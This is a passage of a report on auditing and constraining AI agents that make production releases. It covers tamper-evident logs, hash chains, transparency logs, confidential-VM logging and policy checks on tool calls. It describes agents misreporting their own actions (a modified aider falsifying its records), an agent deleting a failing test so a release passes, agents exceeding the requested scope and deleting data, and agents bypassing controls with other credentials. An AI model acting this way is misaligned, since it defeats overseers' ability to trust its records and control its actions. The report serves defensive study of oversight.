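The second log is useful only if someone other than the audited party writes it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this under a simple model where the audited party may omit its own actions. An investigator who reads only that party's records cannot establish that every action followed the rules, because the records would look the same if the party had left out a violation.

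Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose Maya's company says that Nadia's team approved every production release in October. One release in the cluster's log with no matching entry in a complete approval log would disprove the claim. To support it, the company has to match every release to an approval and show that no release could have avoided the cluster's log.

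In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of having a second writer record an agent's actions. They modified aider, an open-source coding agent, so that it falsified its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. Aider also protected each record with a hash chain, a cryptographic check for later changes. The check passed on all 28 records because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

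The researchers' sandbox kept a separate ledger of the messages between aider and the model, the processes aider started and the files it changed. Checking the records against the ledger, and the ledger against the records, exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

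Reading the records carefully was much less effective. One model that reviewed them flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Records can also be incomplete without deliberate falsification. The unmodified version of SWE-agent, another coding agent, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs.

The detection rates come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they may not carry over to releases. The method also assumes that the operator does not rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues checked this by comparing 708 calls with the model provider's copies, and all of them matched. Maya's company may have a weaker safeguard if the same administrators can edit both the control plane's log and the cluster's.

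### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A hash chain makes each record's hash depend on the record before it:

**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)**

Here eᵢ is record number i, H is a cryptographic hash function and hᵢ is the resulting hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Suppose a release went ahead without a required approval, and someone later edits the second of its four records to hide this. The hashes below are made up and shortened.

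| Record | Content | Stored hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request received | `19c4` | `19c4` |
| 2 | "Approval required", changed to "Approval not required" | `a07e` | `6b92` |
| 3 | Promotion started | `5d31` | `f40c` |
| 4 | Version healthy | `e862` | `03bd` |

An auditor recomputes the hashes in order. The first matches, but the edited second record produces `6b92`, while the log still contains `a07e`. If the editor replaces `a07e` with `6b92`, the mismatch moves to the third record, whose hash depends on the second.

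Someone who controls the whole log can continue this process and replace the last three hashes, so that the altered log passes the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, acknowledges this limit in its own hash chain. The system lets operators export the latest hash to storage elsewhere. If Maya's company had exported `e862` before the edit, an auditor would see that the altered chain ends in `03bd` instead.

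A secret key can prevent people who don't have it from recomputing the hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the system detected all 500 attempts to tamper with a keyed chain through edits, deletions, reordering and forged hashes, but the simulated attackers did not have the key. An administrator who can read the key can still construct a false history that passes verification, so the key needs to be inaccessible to anyone who can edit the log. The same is true of a key used to sign records.

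A plain hash chain, in which each record stores only the hash of the previous one, also protects its last record poorly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested such a chain by attacking ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last record, because no later record stored its hash. The chain also failed to reveal any of the forks, in which an operator keeps two internally valid histories and shows them to different auditors. Publishing hashes outside the system revealed the forks.

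### Storage and hashes outside the operator's control

Append-only storage lets users add records but not change or delete them. Write-once storage enforces this for a set period, so an administrator of the control plane cannot rewrite last week's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. But a customer in a dispute with the company may not trust storage that the company runs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own domain still requires trust in the operator.

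A public transparency log gives outsiders a copy to check. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it back to Haber and Stornetta's use of linked hashes to timestamp documents.

Transparency logs usually arrange hashes in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The operator can prove that a log of a million records includes Maya's release by supplying only about 20 hashes. Another short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Auditors still have to compare the roots they receive, because otherwise an operator could show each of them a different tree.

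The company doesn't need to publish the release records themselves. It can publish one hash for each batch, either in a transparency log or on a blockchain. Until it publishes a batch, someone who takes over the system can rewrite those records undetected. The length of this exposure is approximately:

**exposure = records per batch × average time between records**

At one record a second, a batch of 100 records fills in 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 such records on a low-cost blockchain network would cost $2.30, although this depends on fees and exchange rates. A control plane that handles three releases a day might take weeks to fill a batch, so it should publish hashes after each release or at fixed intervals.

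Nian and colleagues explain that signing an old log protects it only from the moment of signing, because someone may already have changed it.

Hash chains are compatible with retention limits. *aiAuthZ* computes each hash over a digest of the sensitive content, so an operator can erase the content and keep the digest. Maya's company could delete a session after three months and still verify the rest of the chain.

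### The wrong actor

The ticketing records in Cloudflare's example of Joe are complete and unaltered, but they list the wrong actor. Reliably identifying who acted requires evidence beyond the name on the account.

Zhao gives a hypothetical case where an agent's signed log contains three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor would need another record to attribute the email to the agent, such as one that identifies the program that connected to the gateway. Deployment records have the same problem if an engineer copies the key for `release-agent` into a script, because the control plane will record the agent as the actor for the script's requests.

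Approvals have a similar weakness. In another email from Zhao's case, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the authorization server has no matching permission. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded an event for that account. For Maya's release, the record of Nadia's approval should therefore come from the approval gate and match a sign-in record from a separate system. This would rule out an approval reported only by an agent, but someone using Nadia's signed-in device could still approve in her name.

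### The *Auditable Agents* experiments

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability. The examples in the last column apply them to a release.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The trail records a promotion but not the digest |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier refusal and a retry |
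| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action followed the rules? | It has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It identifies the last agent in a chain but not the person who asked |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | An administrator can edit the records undetected |

Checking an action against a policy rule can have three results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record has too little information to tell. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the system logs.

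They also divide the available mechanisms into three classes. Detection examines code and settings before deployment, enforcement checks and records actions as they happen, and recovery reconstructs events afterwards. They argue that a system needs all three, because a code scan cannot show what the agent eventually does and recovery cannot restore a field that nobody recorded. They support this with a separate study of each class.

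A code scanner called Agent Audit reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, in six open-source agent projects. About 64% concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. These findings suggest that the projects lacked basic protections, but they do not measure how many actions were missing from the projects' logs.

The enforcement study used Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay is a weak reason to omit such checks. However, Aegis does not capture the full chain of delegation, and the reported results include no test of whether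 its log survives a crash or an attempt to bypass it.

One method adds a statistical signal to the text each agent generates, so that an auditor with the right key can infer which agent wrote which part, even without logs. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens, the small units of text that models produce. When a test removed all agent identifiers, the reported attribution rate was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Because the method only identifies the source of text, it might show which agent wrote a configuration file, but not which person or program started the promotion.

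All three tools come from the same research group, and no experiment included a complete audit of one system. The evidence shows that individual parts are practical, but not whether an auditor could combine them to reach a correct verdict about a disputed release.

### Omega: a log inside protected memory

An attacker who controls the machine running Aegis or a similar tool may be able to change a record before the tool signs it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Omega, a platform that runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and protects it from changes by the cloud provider.

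Omega's design also separates the agents from the software that supervises them. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The agent passes the call to Omega, because it has no network access of its own.
2. A policy engine outside the agent's memory evaluates the call against written rules.
3. Omega forwards a permitted call or returns an error for a refused one.
4. The logger records the call and the decision in protected memory.
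5. Omega adds the entries to an append-only log and returns the relevant ones to the user with the result.

Omega's storage layer encrypts entries and gives each one a value from a counter that can only increase. If the cloud provider replaces the stored log with an older copy, the counter reveals the substitution. Users can also check that a genuine Omega system produced the log by requesting attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the software on the machine.

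A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds on average, less than 2.5% of the time for a typical model request. Bodea and colleagues give no separate figure for logging. Each turn of an agent's work took 36% longer on average in Omega than in ordinary containers, which lack its memory protection. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine.

The tested prototype lacked both the trusted start-up process and the hardware separation between agents and supervisors. The team estimated that the missing separation would add at most 0.03% to the total time, but it did not test the complete design under attack. A formal proof covers the attestation protocol, assuming the hardware works correctly. The design does not defend against physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from hardware behaviour, or a provider that shuts the machine down.

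Omega also writes log entries in batches for efficiency. If the machine stops before it stores a batch, those entries could be lost, so a deployment service would still need to store each intent before acting. Like a control plane, Omega cannot record actions that bypass it.

### An accurate record of a wrong decision

In the earlier example, the control plane allowed a release after Maya's agent removed a failing test. The release should not have gone ahead, even if the control plane recorded every step correctly and published a hash of the log.

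Omega would have the same problem if its users supplied a rule that did not check for edited tests. Its policy engine would apply the rule correctly, and its log would contain an authentic record of a bad decision. The signed records in *Auditable Agents* cannot prevent this either, because a signature protects the record of a decision whether or not the decision was good. Nadia's approval, even if genuine, would not show that she knew about the missing test.

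To find such decisions, somebody has to judge the release against evidence the original check did not use. Each month, Maya's company could select several permitted releases and ask an engineer not involved in them to review the code, test history and effects in production. The engineer should decide whether each release was justified before seeing the control plane's decision. If the engineer finds a release unjustified, the recorded policy version and facts can help the team work out whether the rule was wrong, an input was misleading or the approver missed something.

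## Does checking requests outside the agent prevent harm?

In most experiments that compare agents with and without an external check on their tool calls, the check sharply reduces harmful actions. However, most of these experiments involve attacks on office assistants, while Maya's company is mainly worried about bad releases. There appears to be no published controlled experiment in which the same agent makes the same releases both with its own credentials and through a delivery control plane.

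### Attacks on office assistants

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent tasks such as handling email, making payments and booking travel. Some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a rule check between the agent and its tools. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a new rule allows messages only to that name. A separate program then checks whether the revision permits anything the old rules did not. If it does, the revision needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval.

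*NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written policy into rules for tool calls. The banking test in *aiAuthZ* used a simpler control, a list of approved payees.

| Check | AgentDojo tasks and model | Attack success without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | All tasks, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | All tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Compiled written policy | Banking, Gemma | 46.5% | 0.0% |
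| Compiled written policy | Slack messages, Llama | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Approved payees | Banking, two 2026 models | 0% | 0% |

On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as much useful work as before on both benchmarks. These results are for a setting that approved every revision automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

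The list of approved payees interfered more with the agents' normal work. Without any attack, it cut the share of tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The test had only 20 pairs of task and attack per condition, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

The success rate can also misstate the harm. Llama's 10.5% includes no completed harmful changes, because the benchmark counts as successes some attempts that the check stopped and some goals that need no tool call. But *NOMOS* also reports harm that the benchmark did not count. Attackers diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine Llama runs on workspace tasks, the agent carried out deletions that an attacker ordered.

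Newer models also resist more attacks on their own, which leaves less harm for a check to prevent. The largest reduction in the table for Progent is with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while both models in the payee test resisted the attack without help. *Bounded Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of enforcement from the model's own resistance by inserting the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the model.

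A check can also run in the operating system. *ActPlane* (2026) tested such a check on 361 personal-assistant tasks, where it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. The agent had generated the safety rules before each task, so some of the remaining failures may come from the rules rather than their enforcement.

*AgentBound* (2025) addresses a different danger, a malicious MCP server that attacks the computer it runs on. In its tests, enforcement added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, but the tests do not show whether a check stops a mistaken agent.

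### Tests on infrastructure

The closest experiment to the choice between the two routes is in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which concerns the recovery of failing services. It compared three kinds of agent on 100 simulated incidents each:

- An agent with full access to kubectl, curl and a shell.
- An agent limited to a fixed set of recovery actions, which a small trusted program validated.
- The same limited agent with a second agent that reviewed its plans.

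An action counted as harmful if it would make a service miss its performance target by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. Restricting agents to fixed actions and validating their requests reduced the harm rate from 77% to 4%. In separate experiments with real injected faults, the restricted agents caused no observed harm, while unrestricted agents often made services worse.

The 77% comes from a simulation that modelled the agents' behaviour and used worst-case assumptions about how damage spreads between services, so it is not an estimate of what would happen in production. More importantly for Maya's company, the experiment did not include an agent with direct access and narrow credentials. Its results therefore support limiting what an agent can do, but they cannot show that a central service has to enforce the limit.

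*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) tested a real agent on a four-machine Kubernetes cluster. The model, Claude Sonnet, could propose only a few types of repair, and a separate program validated each proposal before anything changed. When a fault in one service slowed down another, the agent chose the right service to repair in all five runs, while Kubernetes' automatic scaling never did. But the test did not include an agent without the validator, so it does not measure how much harm the validator prevented.

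The validator allowed 77 of the 78 recorded proposals and rejected one that asked for too many extra copies of a service. It also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, such as an unknown command. The agent may have made few bad proposals because it could choose only from a short list of actions.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) shows that greater caution requires more human involvement. Its system, GuardedAct, tries a repair in a sandbox and then applies a threshold to a score called rollback confidence. As the threshold rises, the system refers more repairs to a person.

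| Threshold | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Under 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Under 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Under 2% | 65% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.55 removes at least two-thirds of the harm and lowers recovery by four percentage points. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.90 lowers recovery by another 25 points and removes much less harm. The results come from one benchmark with five types of fault, so a team would have to find its own threshold.

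Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, tested only the decisions on requests, without running an agent. Their engine made the correct decision on 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic requests and never allowed one that it should have stopped. A role check wrongly allowed 50.5%. This comparison is weak because the benchmark's correct answers follow the same evidence and review rules that VeriWeave applies, and a role check cannot express those rules. Switching off parts of the engine gave a more useful result. Without its check for required evidence, such as an approved change ticket, the engine wrongly allowed 28.7% of requests.

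Evaluating rules added little delay in all these tests. VeriWeave answered 95% of requests within 4 milliseconds when they arrived one at a time, and within 109 milliseconds when 32 arrived together. GuardedAct's sandbox added 8.2 seconds on average. Waiting for a person takes far longer. Nadia's approval in the earlier example took 38 minutes.

### From these tests to a release

A rule that examines a tool's name and arguments works the same way whether the tool sends an email or promotes a release. The percentages are less likely to apply to releases, because AgentDojo measures resistance to an attacker and many bad releases come from ordinary mistakes, such as a vague request or a fault in the new version.

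Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied vague requests with no attacker and no external check. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of operations task, such as rolling back a release in staging, and gave them to five combinations of agent program and model. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the user had asked in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

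Agents exceeded the requested scope most often in the tasks closest to this report's subject. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 16% on tasks such as disabling a test workflow or closing a draft release. Ji and colleagues explain that a change to routing or capacity affects more than the item the user named. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect production, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of runs where the effects would be contained.

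These rates are high partly because many of the instructions were deliberately vague. The study included smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and used imitations of heavy tools such as kubectl. It still suggests that Maya's company should worry more about a misunderstood request than the office benchmarks imply. It doesn't show how many of the mistakes a control plane would have stopped.

A trial on real releases would be slow because harmful releases are fairly rare. Suppose 2% of releases cause harm when agents deploy directly and 1% do when they go through the control plane. A trial would need about 2,300 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At three releases a day, that would take more than four years. Testing on a copy of the system with planted faults could be faster. The trial should also include agents with direct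 access but narrow credentials, to separate the effect of the control plane from the effect of having fewer permissions.

### Major League Baseball's account

Akuity's customer evidence is the Major League Baseball account mentioned earlier. Riley reports that Michael Goodness, a principal DevOps engineer at the league, said the control plane found the 100 or more degraded applications, then traced a systemic problem in one project to its cause in under ten minutes.

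If accurate, this is valuable to an operations team. However, Riley's report does not state how long the same work took before, so it does not show how much time the product saved. It also gives no example of the control plane blocking a harmful action. An agent with read-only access to the same data might have found the same applications without being able to release anything.

### A permitted action can still be wrong

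Version 2.4.1 could pass every test and still charge customers twice. Checking the request cannot reveal this fault, because it is in the package. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, therefore recommends controls that continue after a request is approved, including a limited first stage, conditions that must hold after the change, and a rollback.

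The experiments support part of this advice. The reviewing agent in *Rebooting Microreboot* reduced harm further by rejecting plans that used only allowed actions but were unsafe in context. GuardedAct's sandbox caught many repairs with large simulated side effects, even when the diagnosis was unreliable. Neither experiment measured how well a staged release catches a faulty version.

A control plane can also correctly carry out a request that is itself wrong. It can require the agent to name a version and an environment, but the model may guess them. In the study by Ji and colleagues, among runs in which the agent acted, it did exactly the right thing in 68% when the instruction uniquely identified the target and in 9% when the instruction was vaguest about the target. The control plane should therefore show Maya the resolved target before the release starts.

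The agent program also affects how often a model asks the user a question. The same small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 11% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, for example through a dedicated tool.

A permitted call can also have unsafe contents. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that permissions for individual calls cannot detect sensitive data in an ordinary argument sent to an approved destination. In a release, this data could be a password in a configuration value, so the pipeline needs a separate scan for secrets.

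### An agent with a senior engineer's rights

If Maya can delete the production environment and her agent has the same permissions, the agent can still delete it when its requests go through a central service. Agents also do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that works. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure.

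*InfraBench* (2026) reports three destructive file operations in a review of action logs from 515 trials of infrastructure work. One agent deleted the live data of a database replica it was supposed to repair, and another wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group. The counts come from a screened sample of logs, so three in 515 is not an estimate of the risk.

The remedy is to give the agent less power than its user, as the intersection rule described earlier does. A system called AgenTRIM goes further and restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. Another option is to have one agent investigate with read-only access and a separate agent make repairs.

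*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example rule for the Kubernetes API server that stops agents from deleting services or reducing them to zero copies, even if the agents' roles permit it. A blocked agent gets an error message with instructions to propose the deletion through Git instead. The rule covers two common types of workload but not storage volumes, the kind of resource the agent deleted in the PocketOS case. The paper reports no measurements, so the best evidence for narrowing an agent's powers is still the simulated fall in harm from 77% to 4%.

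### Credentials left elsewhere

An agent can bypass a control plane if it finds another working credential. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a separate connector holds the credentials and needs a current permission before each consequential action. This design still does not control older programs and consoles that do not use the connector. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Progent, which cannot check tools built into the agent when it runs as a proxy, such as a shell that does not go through MCP.

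Two further barriers reduce the problem. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network route to the Kubernetes API server. If the agent reaches the server another way using its own token, the server's rule against deletions still applies. But that rule recognises agents by their service accounts, so it would not stop an agent that used Maya's kubectl credentials. A stricter rule would accept production changes only from Argo CD, the control plane and an emergency account.

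A team can test whether these barriers work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends two tests:

1. Attempt a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary identity and confirm that the system refuses it.
2. Attempt the permitted change with the more powerful identity and confirm that it succeeds, while similar destructive actions still fail.

The team should repeat both tests after any change to a role, token or tool, because permissions can change without anyone changing the agent. For Maya's company, the first test would include attempting a release with kubectl from the machine where the agent runs. The way access control works and the PocketOS case both strongly support these measures, but no experiment in this report measures how often organisations succeed in removing every other route.

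### Mistakes in the policy

*NOMOS* describes two different mistakes. In one travel task, the check let an attacker add a calendar event because the compiled rule was weaker than the written policy. In another, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The rule worked as written, but the policy did not forbid this. Translating the policy into rules more accurately would prevent only the first mistake.

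Automatically written rules help but still need review. For *AgentBound*, researchers generated access rules for 296 popular MCP servers, and the developers who responded judged 80.9% of them correct without changes. On ASB, rules that people wrote with extra knowledge of the tasks reduced Progent's remaining 3.9% to zero.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that a policy mistake may create a vulnerability or block legitimate work, so tests need examples of both. Kaptein and colleagues suggest starting from standard templates, so that writing a policy mostly means choosing settings.

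Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose running saved requests through each new version of the policy before it takes effect. This shows the team which requests would now be allowed, refused or sent for review when they weren't before. If a change to the payments policy would allow a release that the old version refused, someone should explain why before the change goes live. This catches unintended changes, but not mistakes that both versions share.

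### One service with all the keys

A control plane replaces credentials on many laptops with a single service that can change every environment. This leaves fewer credentials to protect but increases the damage if someone takes over that service. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends a single enforcement point because it applies the same rules to every agent, but notes that centralisation has practical drawbacks.

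The company can limit the damage by splitting up the credentials. A separate runner for each environment, with short-lived credentials, prevents a fault in staging from reaching production. The cluster's own admission rules can reject an unsigned package even if the control plane requests its deployment. Backups need separate protection, so the control plane should have no credential that can delete the payments backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a production database and its backups as one point of failure because a single route led to both, although the architecture diagram showed them as separate.

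A central service can also stop releases when it fails. Suppose the sign-in service, the policy engine and the control plane each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All three are available for:

**0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time**

Agents would then be unable to release for about 26 hours a year. Version 2.4.0 would keep serving customers during an outage, and most new releases can wait. But rollbacks are often urgent, so the emergency access described earlier must not depend on these three services, and the company should practise using it.

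There is little evidence on how often such outages occur or how well the remedies work. In a load test on a single server, VeriWeave handled 40,040 requests without a failure, but the test does not show how the service would behave if its database or network failed.

### Strict rules and other routes

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested their engine on 150 cases grounded in EU and Austrian law, a third of them about enterprise IT and software operations. Two people labelled the cases independently and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80 of the requests. VeriWeave unnecessarily delayed 30 of those 80 (37.5%) by sending them to a person for review, and so did the general policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar.

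Gemma 4, a language model, sent only one of the 80 for review. None of the four systems allowed any of the 70 requests that the labellers would have stopped. However, 70 cases are too few to rule out rare failures, and the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. It would be safer to use the model to help reviewers sort the queue and to keep fixed rules for the final decision.

A refusal can also contribute to a delay during an incident. In one run of *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain live services, an agent correctly identified the service with a bad release. It then made two ineffective configuration changes, and a policy check rejected its next attempted fix. The agent started the correct rollback only two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late to help. The two ineffective changes contributed to the delay as well as the policy check. In a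 different test application, another agent responded to the same type of fault with a rollback within three minutes.

A refusal message that names the permitted alternative, such as the approved rollback, could shorten the agent's search for another option. A team can also reduce unnecessary reviews by having the rule check the facts that reviewers keep looking up. If a reviewer always approves a release after seeing its test results, the rule could check those results and require the reviewer's approval only for releases with a database change.

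If a rule remains slow, people may stop using the control plane. Nobody has measured this for releases, but the earlier figures on Claude Code users turning off permission prompts suggest that it is a real risk. Maya's company can look for the same behaviour when it regularly compares the two logs. If the number of production changes without a matching request rises after a rule becomes stricter, the team should ask the engineers who made those changes what the rule prevented them from doing.
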